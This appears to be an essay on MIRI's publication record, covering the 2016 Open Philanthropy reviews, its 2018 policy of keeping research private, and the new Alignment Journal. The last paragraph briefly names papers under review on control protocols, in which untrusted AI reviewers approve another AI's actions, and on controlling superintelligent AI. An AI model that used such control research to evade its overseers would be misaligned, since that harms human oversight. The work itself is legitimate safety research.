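Schwarz's account of the rejected paper on functional decision theory is unusual because outsiders seldom learned what happened to MIRI's manuscripts. MIRI was more open about whether it wanted to publish in journals. In 2016 a funder paid academics to review some of MIRI's papers and released many of the reviews.

### The argument of 2011

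In 2011 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently left an IT job to work on AI risk, pointed out on LessWrong that the institute had existed for ten years without publishing a paper in an established peer-reviewed journal. He thought such papers would impress donors, make the institute look less like a cult and attract useful criticism.

Much of Muehlhauser's advice was about vocabulary. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky had argued, roughly, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He used the word "volition" for the sense in which someone who picks box A, wrongly believing that it holds the diamond, really wants box B. Philosophers would say that this person wants the diamond as an end and box A only as a means, and they had already written extensively about what people would want if fully informed. A journal would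 expect Yudkowsky to use the existing terms or explain what was wrong with them. Schwarz later made a similar complaint about the FDT paper.

Muehlhauser soon gave the other side in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He wrote that papers Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had put on websites seemed to have more influence than their published counterparts. He added that journal papers took a lot of time and money, that journals disliked novelty, and that it was easier to collaborate with academics who already knew how to get published. A mathematically trained reader replied that mathematicians are more likely to look at a preprint if a major journal has accepted it. Another said that referees' demands tend to turn a fairly good paper into a very good one.

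### The reviews of 2016

By 2016 MIRI had published some conference papers, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had recently taken up AI risk, was considering how much to give it. Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work hard to judge because it did not fit any one academic subfield. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, preferably by newer staff, and MIRI sent five.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to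 understand MIRI's research agenda.

Two of the papers described the separate methods that logical induction later reconciled. "Inductive Coherence" presented the method that respects logical links between statements. One outside reviewer objected that its algorithm was extremely slow and gave no indication of how close its current estimate was to the final one. The reviewer liked the general area but thought the authors had "no real computer science sensibilities", according to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

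"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. If the result of the $n$th computation arrives after a delay of $e^n$ steps, only about 13 results have come in after a million steps, too few to show which of several forecasters is best. The paper therefore sets an easier goal. It assumes that one forecaster makes the best possible use of the available evidence, and proves that its algorithm eventually does as well as that forecaster.

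One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another thought a postdoc or junior professor would need a couple of weeks to derive them, and then a month or two to write a correct proof. Both doubted that the paper's proofs were rigorous, and the second listed specific gaps. MIRI's Jessica Taylor later posted clarifications.

The reviewers were much more impressed by "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a logic used in software that checks proofs. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe, and the new version must do the same for its successor. Because of Gödel's theorem, the program can't rely on a proof that its own logical system is consistent, but a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is. Fallenstein and Kumar made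 systems stronger by adding assumptions that extremely large infinite sets exist. A program that starts with ten of these assumptions can approve a successor that uses nine, which can approve one that uses eight, and so on. They also wrote software that proves the necessary theorems automatically.

The outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program.

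Before the reviews began, Soares predicted how the outside reviewers would react. He published the forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Paper | Soares's forecast: bad | Middling | Good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Clearly written, but neither outside reviewer was excited |
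| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Little new, with doubtful proofs |
| Optimal Predictors | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

Soares did well on the first two and underestimated the last, the only one of the four that had already passed peer review at an academic conference. "Optimal Predictors" was an unfinished draft.

### A graduate student's output

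Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its agent foundations agenda. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agenda would do less to reduce AI risk than other research it might fund. Its advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. They compared all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They thought a supervised student would get much more done.

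The comparison covers only the selected results, not all of MIRI's work, but it suggests that MIRI's staff, unlike Hutter's students, lacked a supervisor who knew the field's literature and standards. The reviewers' complaints about unfamiliar notation and missing references fit this explanation.

Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of \$1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave \$500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant so far. Open Philanthropy made this grant because it was unsure of its own assessment, valued MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem, thought traditional funders were unlikely to support such research, and wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. These reasons had little to do with the papers. Open Philanthropy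 listed MIRI's limited engagement with academia among its reservations.

### MIRI's reply

Soares agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was very compelling alone. In an online discussion that autumn, he said that MIRI had finished the proof in the second paper in less than a week. The hard part, he said, was noticing that a good reasoner needs both methods and that their obvious versions conflict. Reviewers who looked at each paper separately could easily miss this.

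Yudkowsky had defended a similar standard before the reviews. In an email that Soares published, Yudkowsky wrote that a technique useful in a future safe AI would probably have a very simple core, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think it obvious. He regarded a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

Logical induction supports Soares's account of those two papers, since Garrabrant and colleagues produced a much stronger theory within months by trying to combine them. But Yudkowsky's standard is hard for an outsider to apply, because a simple idea may look obvious either when someone has finally understood the problem or when it was always obvious.

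Soares wrote that MIRI deliberately looked for "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", meaning deep problems that might be easy but did not suit the standard methods of computer science. Such problems were often an awkward fit for academia, which was part of the reason for having a nonprofit work on them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, argued in the online discussion that a nonprofit could ignore the academic pressure to publish or perish, so MIRI would be foolish to recreate it. He added that MIRI planned to publish more at leading venues such as UAI.

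Bensinger also objected to the choice of papers. MIRI had offered Open Philanthropy the paper on the grain of truth problem, the only one of its submissions written with academic readers in mind, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The reason may have been that Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid earlier collaborations with Christiano, who had helped to invent reflective oracles. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any of the four sent for review.

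A critic named Gregory was unconvinced, arguing that if people doubted the technical quality of MIRI's work, MIRI should have sent whatever academics would rate most highly. Soares replied that MIRI had little to choose from because it had released only ten papers directly related to its agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. Soares also blamed a misunderstanding, saying that the low forecasts were meant as a warning that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but that Open Philanthropy took the warning to apply only to the outside reviews.

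Gregory's more serious objection was to the idea that the reviewers had failed to understand. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had spent those 100 hours. If MIRI could not persuade Dewey, it had little hope of persuading other AI researchers, and it risked looking more like a mystical tradition than a research group. Soares accepted much of the blame for explaining the agenda badly. His admission only partly answers the charge of mysticism, because a journal referee would have far less time than Dewey and could not question Soares in person.

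Gregory also bet Carl Shulman \$1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would be no more favourable. He lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI.

### The grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy (2017) raised its support to \$3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work before. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach.

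On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now thought there was a robust case that the research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. One enthusiastic expert is not much evidence about a whole research programme, but a funder can reasonably take a chance that a referee would not. Good Ventures, the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists a further grant to MIRI of \$2,652,500 over two years.

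### Closed by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Nate Soares gave several reasons, the first being that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders slowed MIRI's work and few outsiders seemed to benefit.

Another reason was that the ideas might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, and that nobody could tell which in advance. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI could safely publish anything like it. Probability theory by itself cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it helped researchers develop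 the neural networks that can.

Soares also said that researchers had been avoiding some lines of thought for fear of where they might lead. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep ideas private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to release.

MIRI's ideas could be dangerous even if outsiders had no use for them, provided the dangerous uses would take years to appear, as Soares expected. But this reasoning could justify keeping almost any basic research secret.

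In a footnote, Soares gave a reason other than secrecy for the shortage of papers. MIRI saw its work as a way to become less confused, and Soares knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose message was "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". Once someone had stated Y, it usually sounded obvious. Soares apologised that the papers written for academic publication had therefore explained their purpose poorly.

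MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Soares wrote that MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because money was less of a constraint than before. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* reported that MIRI was the first prominent AI research organisation to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, thought the step was useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

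The policy allowed exceptions. MIRI and Evan Hubinger, who joined after an internship at OpenAI, agreed that Hubinger's research would stay public by default. Hubinger worked on inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the goal it was trained for, and wanted to collaborate with other laboratories. MIRI also kept releasing some of its agent foundations work, including "Embedded Agency", a long introduction to the subject by Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

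### Counting the output

The reference list in Soares's 2016 reply shows roughly where MIRI's technical work was appearing before the policy. It contains twelve papers by MIRI's researchers and their co-authors, not counting a blog post, a correction and a grant proposal. This table sorts the papers by the year and venue given in the list.

| Year | Published proceedings | Workshop | Preprint, working paper or draft |
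|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2016 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

None of the papers Soares cited had appeared in a journal. Five had appeared in proceedings, two of them from a conference on artificial general intelligence, where many people already cared about MIRI's questions. Soares cited the papers to answer particular criticisms, so his list is not a full bibliography. Referees later accepted versions of at least two of the unpublished papers, Critch's on Löb's theorem and "Logical Induction".

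A paper could also take years to go from technical report to book. Soares's "The Value Learning Problem" came out as a MIRI technical report in January 2015, was presented in an edited version at a workshop in 2016, and was reprinted in a book in 2018.

MIRI listed its notable public results for 2018, most of them forum posts, under five headings. Garrabrant had forecast the year's progress under each heading and scored the progress afterwards as 1 (limited), 2 (weak to modest) or 3 (modest). The first column of numbers counts each listed result or write-up once.

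| Topic | Items | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (trusting successors and other agents) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (keeping an agent's parts from working against it) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The scores fell short of the forecasts partly because MIRI kept more of its work private than Garrabrant had expected. MIRI described the public results as interesting but not groundbreaking, and warned against using them to judge its overall progress. At least one of the 34 also appeared at a major conference. MIRI research associate Stuart Armstrong had co-written a NeurIPS paper on why observers cannot infer an irrational agent's preferences by looking for the simplest explanation of its behaviour.

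### The turn to policy

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. The push was mainly MIRI's newer work, which involved building software and which MIRI had kept most private. MIRI was therefore probably not hiding a major success.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in January 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. After the release of ChatGPT, politicians and the public had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

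One staff member disagreed in a note to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength. This person wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards, and to help build an academic consensus about the risks. Bourgon had said that MIRI would expand its research team, but later that year MIRI and its Agent Foundations team separated.

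Some readers of the announcement asked why MIRI still published its main arguments on forums if it wanted to persuade governments. One answer was that academic publishing is ten to a hundred times slower than the press. A critic replied that MIRI had held these views for decades, which was plenty of time.

### Rejected, unsubmitted or unwritten

If a piece of MIRI's research never appeared in a journal or at a conference, a venue may have rejected it, or nobody may have submitted it or even written it up. Rejections are the hardest to trace, because authors seldom announce them. Schwarz's account establishes that the main paper on functional decision theory was rejected. In 2016, Soares told Open Philanthropy to expect reviews like those MIRI had received from IJCAI, a large AI conference. He thought reviewers would likely find the work well written and correct, but perhaps not difficult,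 and unclear in its purpose. He did not name the paper IJCAI had reviewed or say whether the conference had accepted it. MIRI also submitted the full paper on logical induction to journals, but the result is not publicly known.

MIRI sometimes had little reason to submit its work to academic venues. Bensinger described "Optimal Predictors" as useful research that would do little to build relationships with academics, and said only that MIRI might later revise it for publication. Most of the 2018 results were forum posts, which researchers would have had to turn into papers before submitting them to a conference.

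Other results remained unpublished. In 2018 Soares reported solving the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda, about how an agent can trust its successors, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". MIRI still called the paper forthcoming in its review of that year. The same review mentions a way to make logical induction Bayesian, which Sam Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had developed but not yet written up.

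## What separates the work that was published from the work that was not

This table lists eleven cases of research on agents, with the place where each first appeared and the best venue that accepted it.

| Work | Inherited formalism | Type of result | Authors' positions | First venue | Best venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Solomonoff's prior, reinforcement learning | Definition, later theorems | Hutter and his doctoral students | Preprint, 2000 | COLT, 2002 and 2015 |
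| Grain of truth | Bayesian game theory, computability | Solution to an open problem | A doctoral student and two MIRI staff | MIRI report, 2015 | UAI, 2016 |
| Incentives in causal influence diagrams | Influence diagrams, causal graphs | Sound and complete tests | DeepMind staff, doctoral students | Preprint, 2019 | AAAI, 2021 |
| World models | Causal graphs, reinforcement learning | Theorems | Mainly DeepMind staff | ICLR, 2024 | ICLR, 2024; ICML, 2025 |
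| Program equilibrium | Game theory | Folk theorem | Academics | *Theory and Decision*, 1988 | *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2004 |
| FairBot and PrudentBot | Provability logic | Known theorem applied to a new game | MIRI staff, a graduate student, technology workers | LessWrong, 2013 | AAAI workshop, 2014 |
| Löb's theorem for limited proofs | Provability logic | New version of a known theorem | MIRI research fellow | Preprint, 2016 | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
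| Logical induction | Probability theory, betting arguments | Definition, algorithm, theorems | MIRI researchers | MIRI manuscript, 2016 | TARK, 2017 (short version) |
| Functional decision theory, main paper | Decision theory, causal graphs | Philosophical argument | MIRI staff | Preprint, 2017 | None |
| Functional decision theory, joint paper | Decision theory, causal graphs | Philosophical argument | An academic philosopher and Soares of MIRI | Workshop, 2017 | *The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |
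| Selection theorems | Decision theory | Research programme | Writer on LessWrong | LessWrong, 2021 | None |

No single factor separates the successes from the failures. Work on provability logic, for example, led to both a workshop paper and an article in the leading logic journal, and MIRI's staff wrote some of the most successful papers and some of the least successful. Each of the five main explanations people have offered fits at least one case badly.

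### Referees who knew the formalism

A paper that uses established mathematics can go to referees who already work with it. Tom Everitt and his co-authors used Judea Pearl's causal graphs, so many AI researchers could check their work. John Wentworth's question about the "type signature" of an agent did not belong to any existing field.

The main paper on functional decision theory fits this explanation poorly. Philosophers had argued about Newcomb's problem for almost fifty years, and the journal found a specialist, Schwarz, to referee the paper. Because he knew the subject, he found more to object to, including the paper's omission of earlier theories.

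Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford, had a similar experience with many more journals. Armstrong (2011) proposed a decision theory for anthropic problems, which concern what people can infer from their own existence or their place in the world. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, and if it lands tails, they wake her twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether she should put the probability of tails at 1/2 or 2/3 when she wakes.

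Armstrong's approach replaces this question with one about what she should do. Suppose that at each waking she can pay $x$ dollars for a ticket worth \$1 if the coin landed tails. Whatever she decides, she will decide the same at every waking. If she always buys, her expected total gain is

$$\tfrac12(-x) + \tfrac12 \cdot 2(1-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

so she should buy at any price below 2/3 of a dollar. If she cares about her average gain per waking instead, the second waking no longer counts extra, and she should buy only below 1/2. Both of the disputed numbers come back as prices, and which one is right depends on what she wants.

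In the comments on a LessWrong post, *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong listed seven philosophy journals that had rejected the paper, some after asking for revisions. They included *Synthese*, which published the paper on reward tampering, and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which published the joint paper on functional decision theory. Some referees found the work unimportant, and others were committed to treating the subject as one about probability. Those who disliked the explanations disagreed about what was wrong with them. Armstrong thought specialists in anthropic probability saw the paper as "an interesting irrelevance", because it called their question meaningless and answered a different one. Armstrong admitted that the paper had not cited work on the foundations of probability that might have supported this position.

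Whether referees already want an answer to a paper's question seems to matter more than their knowledge of the formalism, which is not enough on its own. Game theorists had wanted a solution to the grain of truth problem since 1993, and decision analysts had wanted a complete test for value of information since at least 1999.

### A theorem that can stand alone

Referees can check a theorem without sharing the author's reasons for proving it. For example, a logician could approve of Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem without caring about cooperation between computer programs.

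By this standard, logical induction should have done at least as well. But its full manuscript was probably too long for most referees, and only the short version appears to have been published. Critch's article was easier to publish because its central result was a single theorem in notation that logicians already used.

Some published work had no theorem to support its main claim. Hutter's 2001 conference paper gave reasons to expect AIXI to be optimal but did not prove it. *Minds and Machines* accepted Legg and Hutter's article for its definition of intelligence, and the joint paper on functional decision theory relies on thought experiments. Philosophers read the journals that published these two papers, and they are used to judging definitions and arguments. A theorem is therefore most useful to an author who wants to publish in mathematics or computer science, and even there it has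 to be short enough to check.

### Authors who needed publications

Hutter's doctoral students needed papers to get academic jobs, while MIRI's staff could keep their jobs without publishing. Rob Bensinger of MIRI regarded that freedom as an advantage.

Critch is an exception, since he spent about three years getting a theorem from preprint to journal while MIRI was his stated affiliation. Preston McAfee, an economist, is the opposite exception. He wrote the first known paper on programs that recognise each other and left it unpublished. Armstrong worked at a university and kept submitting, without success.

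A story that Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, told in the comments on Armstrong's post illustrates how an academic career can change a person's response to rejection. As an intern at an industrial laboratory, Dai found a simple improvement to a widely used cryptographic tool, spent a month or two writing it up with help from a mentor who had been a professor, and sent the paper to a top conference. The reviewers rejected it with comments too short to show Dai how to improve it, and none seemed to have understood the main idea. The mentor was not surprised and wanted to discuss where to send it next, but Dai decided to have nothing more to do with academic publishing.

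The mentor's persistence can make a great difference. Suppose every venue accepts 20% of papers, roughly the rate at a selective computer science conference, and decides independently. A typical paper then has a 20% chance at the first venue and a 79% chance of at least one acceptance in seven tries. If the venues accept only 5%, which is more than Schwarz reports for top philosophy journals, the chance over seven tries is 30%. Armstrong's seven rejections would then be the most likely result even for a typical paper. In practice, referees often dislike the same things, so persistence helps less than these figures suggest.

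A researcher who needs publications has a reason to behave like the mentor. This incentive better explains how often people submit papers than which papers referees accept.

### MIRI's decision not to submit

After 2018 MIRI kept most of its new research private, and most of what it released in 2018 went straight to forums. This work did not appear in academic venues because referees never saw it, not because they rejected it.

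But this explanation does not fit MIRI's two best-known manuscripts. The main paper on functional decision theory was submitted to a journal, and MIRI's staff said they were submitting the logical induction paper too. In the years before MIRI adopted its policy of keeping research private, its researchers published at UAI and presented at several workshops.

A decision not to submit may also be a response to earlier rejections. Dai came to prefer mailing lists and forums after a bad experience with reviewers. Soares told Open Philanthropy to expect reviews like those MIRI had received from the IJCAI conference, where reviewers found the purpose of the work unclear. An organisation that expects such reviews has less reason to spend months preparing a paper. MIRI's separate reasons for secrecy cannot account for the shortage of journal articles before 2018.

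### Weaker or unfinished work

The unpublished work may simply have been weaker, which would fit several cases well. In 2016, outside reviewers found gaps in the proofs of one MIRI paper and little new in it, and another paper they saw was an unfinished draft. In his post on selection theorems, Wentworth asked for theorems that nobody had yet proved.

Logical induction is again the hardest case to explain by a difference in quality. It impressed the outside expert whose review helped MIRI win its larger grant in 2017, and academics have built on it since. Nobody has explained how it might be weaker than Hutter's 2001 conference paper.

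A paper's quality is also hard to separate from its review history, because referees improve papers. Schwarz thought that more revision could probably have made the paper on functional decision theory publishable. Colleagues helped improve the paper on FairBot by finding holes in its arguments. A paper that has had no critical readers will usually look less finished than one that has had several, even if the ideas are equally good.

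### Fewer independent cases than there seem to be

Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt were all Hutter's doctoral students. Legg co-founded DeepMind, where Everitt developed the work on causal incentives and co-wrote the causal theorem on world models. Leike led the work on the grain of truth problem. The first four rows of the table are therefore all connected to one supervisor. If Hutter taught his students how to choose a problem and where to send the result, these four successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and any explanation that fits Hutter's group would fit all of them.

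The cases on MIRI's side also have people in common. Soares co-wrote both papers on functional decision theory. Paul Christiano helped invent reflective oracles, devised PrudentBot and later advised the funder that reviewed MIRI's work.

The way the cases were chosen is also a problem. AIXI and the causal influence diagrams attract attention partly because they succeeded, and it is easy to overlook unpublished papers by the same people. A fair comparison would start with everything each group submitted, but no such list exists. Without one, differences in output are hard to interpret, since a group that submits ten times as many papers will publish ten times as many even if referees accept both groups' papers at the same rate.

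Rejections usually become public only when someone discloses them, as Schwarz did as a referee and Armstrong and Dai did as authors. Hutter's and Everitt's papers may also have been rejected several times before they were accepted. The Alignment Journal, founded in 2026, plans to announce each paper that passes its editors' first check, so outsiders can work out which ones were never published. Its founders acknowledge that this may discourage some authors.

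### Is publication worth the cost?

MIRI's researchers often said they had better uses for their time than writing for journals. David Krueger, who works on machine learning at a university, disputed this in *Publish or perish*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Krueger had urged several safety researchers outside academia to publish in machine learning venues. They answered that they could just talk to each other, since everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them. Krueger replied that they could not talk to people they had never heard of, some of whom might have valuable expertise. The researchers conceded this but said they did not know how to write such papers and had no time to learn.

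Krueger concluded that funders should make grants conditional on producing work that outsiders can follow. The post also suggests, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their subject, because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled competitors stay away. Several readers objected that anyone can open a forum post, while many journals charge for access. One thought researchers were much more likely to avoid publishing because the process bored them.

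The most detailed reply came from an alignment researcher who worked largely on neuroscience and had published no refereed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work. The researcher argued that a blog post without the community's jargon is about as likely as a conference paper to reach machine learning researchers and takes far less time to write, and that preparing conference papers would halve some people's research output or push them towards different problems. The researcher wrote posts for neuroscientists, emailed them about their papers, and believed that this introduced the ideas to far more of them than a journal article would have. Researchers who did publish refereed papers sometimes said that nobody outside their own circle had read their work as closely as the referees did.

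A defender of publication answered that few people are so energetic, and that this researcher already had a doctorate, while beginners need some other proof of competence. The defender added that an author does all the work of publishing a paper but gets only a small part of the benefit, so authors who consider only their own benefit will write too few. Researchers can also easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly recognise their work as a repetition of something older.

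LessWrong's rediscovery of program equilibrium supports that last argument, although Howard had also repeated McAfee's unpublished result. But researchers with ties to the community found its work wherever it appeared. Richens and Everitt cite Wentworth's forum post, and academics use the long preprint on logical induction. The two commenters agreed that a preprint is often a good compromise, because it can be cited and takes much less effort than a refereed paper.

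Others thought academics should copy the forums. A former neuroscientist wrote in the comments on *Publish or perish* that waiting for peer review was an "insane slowdown". The commenter added that neuroscientists had considered open publication with credit for reviewers around 2003 but were too set in their ways to adopt it.

Dai made the general case in *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*. On a forum, every specialist can see all the new work in a field, so only one of them has to notice a promising idea and tell the rest. Suppose each specialist has a 10% chance of seeing the value of an unusual paper. If 20 of them come across it, the chance that at least one will speak up is 88%. If a journal sends it to two referees and both must approve, the chance that it is accepted is 1%.

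The same arithmetic applies to bad papers, however. If each of the 20 readers has a 10% chance of being taken in by a bad paper, 88% of bad papers will also find a champion. Dai answered that comments are public, so people face consequences for foolish ones, and that cranks are easy to recognise. An academic in the discussion disagreed about the cranks and had given up trying to deal with them. Another participant described an article that two anonymous reviewers had greatly improved by finding important flaws, and doubted that they would have commented if it had simply appeared online.

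Dai still thought peer review could help universities compare candidates and help outsiders decide which experts to trust. But Dai feared that if the alignment community rewarded publications, people would soon be writing papers just to raise their publication counts. Basing grants on forum discussions would not solve the problem, because the discussions might become political once money depended on them. Dai preferred several kinds of institution, so that they would not all make the same mistakes.

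### Looking for the missing referees

Two recent projects help test whether agent foundations lacked suitable referees. The founders of the Alignment Journal partly attribute the gaps between existing venues to a shortage of appropriate reviewers. They want to publish work that needs stricter review than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference, for example because it does not improve any benchmark score.

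An earlier attempt came from ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. Its organisers had worried mainly about getting enough papers for a volume of proceedings. They received enough and thought the quality was good, but took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers. They had randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. This suggests that the difficulty was matching submissions with suitable reviewers, rather than finding authors or people willing to review.

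The organisers offered reviewers for the next volume, from the 2025 conference, \$200 for a useful review and \$400 for an excellent one, with \$100 more for a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses. The Alignment Journal reprinted some of these summaries, including Daniel Herrmann's summary of Abram Demski's paper on updateless decision theory.

Demski tries to define a fair decision problem, one that rewards or punishes agents only for what they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares had relied on such a distinction to defend their verdict on Newcomb's problem. Demski also proves that in certain fair problems, an updateless agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, and gives conditions under which that trust is justified. Herrmann warned readers that the theorems need strong assumptions and that the proofs may be an anticlimax, and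 thought the paper's value lay in its clearer concepts. In 2018, Soares knew of no AI venue for papers whose main result was less confusion. Herrmann's summary shows that a competent referee could recommend a paper of nearly that kind, at least for conference proceedings that did not count as a final publication.

The Alignment Journal opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026 and lists "Decision theory, game theory, and agent foundations" among the subjects it especially wants. It will consider attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason, as well as papers that are not strictly new but bring existing ideas together well. A paper must be correct, give some insight into intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read at the time. The editors decline research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution,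 so Wentworth's programme might still have trouble there.

"Logical Induction" would suit the Alignment Journal's subject, but it might have trouble meeting the journal's rules. The journal accepts longer versions of conference papers only if they add something substantial, and omitted proofs alone don't count. The full manuscript would have to qualify through its algorithm and the further properties it establishes. A reader asked the journal's founders about very speculative philosophy, which would be especially hard to referee, and they called it a big question that they were still discussing.

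The journal has recruited people from both the academic and the forum traditions. Its seven advisers, who do not usually handle papers, include Marcus Hutter, Paul Christiano and Vincent Conitzer, who worked on simulation-based program equilibria. The eight senior editors, who include Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI, make the scholarly decisions and usually recruit another editor to lead each paper's review. Most of these people were active long before 2026, so if referees were missing earlier, it was probably because no editor had the job of finding them, rather than because nobody was qualified.

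A commenter on *Review AI alignment posts*, an earlier LessWrong discussion, was less hopeful, thinking that much alignment research was confused or poorly argued but that reviews would help only if the reviewers reasoned better than the authors, which seemed unlikely. Paying reviewers cannot make them reason better, though it may persuade someone who reasons well to spend a week on another person's proof. The Alignment Journal expected to pay roughly \$500 to \$2,000 for a review. One schedule it considered pays \$100 plus \$20 a page, not counting appendices, and doubles the sum for excellent work. The manuscript on logical induction has about 80 pages before its appendices, so a reviewer would earn \$1,700 for an ordinary review or \$3,400 for an excellent one, with nothing extra for checking the fifty pages of appendices.

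Established fields also have trouble matching papers with referees. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced in October that it would take submissions all year, partly because its old conference timetable had led it to choose reviewers who were available but not necessarily expert. Hutter's students and DeepMind's researchers published despite such problems, so poor matching alone cannot explain why MIRI published less. Poor matching may do more harm to papers on unfamiliar questions, because a referee from the wrong field cannot see why the result matters.

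In late October 2026 the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review, and anyone could volunteer to referee them. One extends the theorem of Richens and colleagues on world models to agents that act at random and cannot see the whole state of their environment. It had one of the two reviewers it needed. Two other theoretical papers had none. One is about when a panel of AI reviewers, none fully trustworthy, can safely approve another AI's actions, and the other is about when an imperfect substitute for human values leads to catastrophe. A critical survey of ways to control superintelligent AI had two of its three reviewers. In all, three of nine places were filled. One would expect more if specialists had been waiting eagerly for such a venue, but the journal had been open to everyone for less than two weeks.
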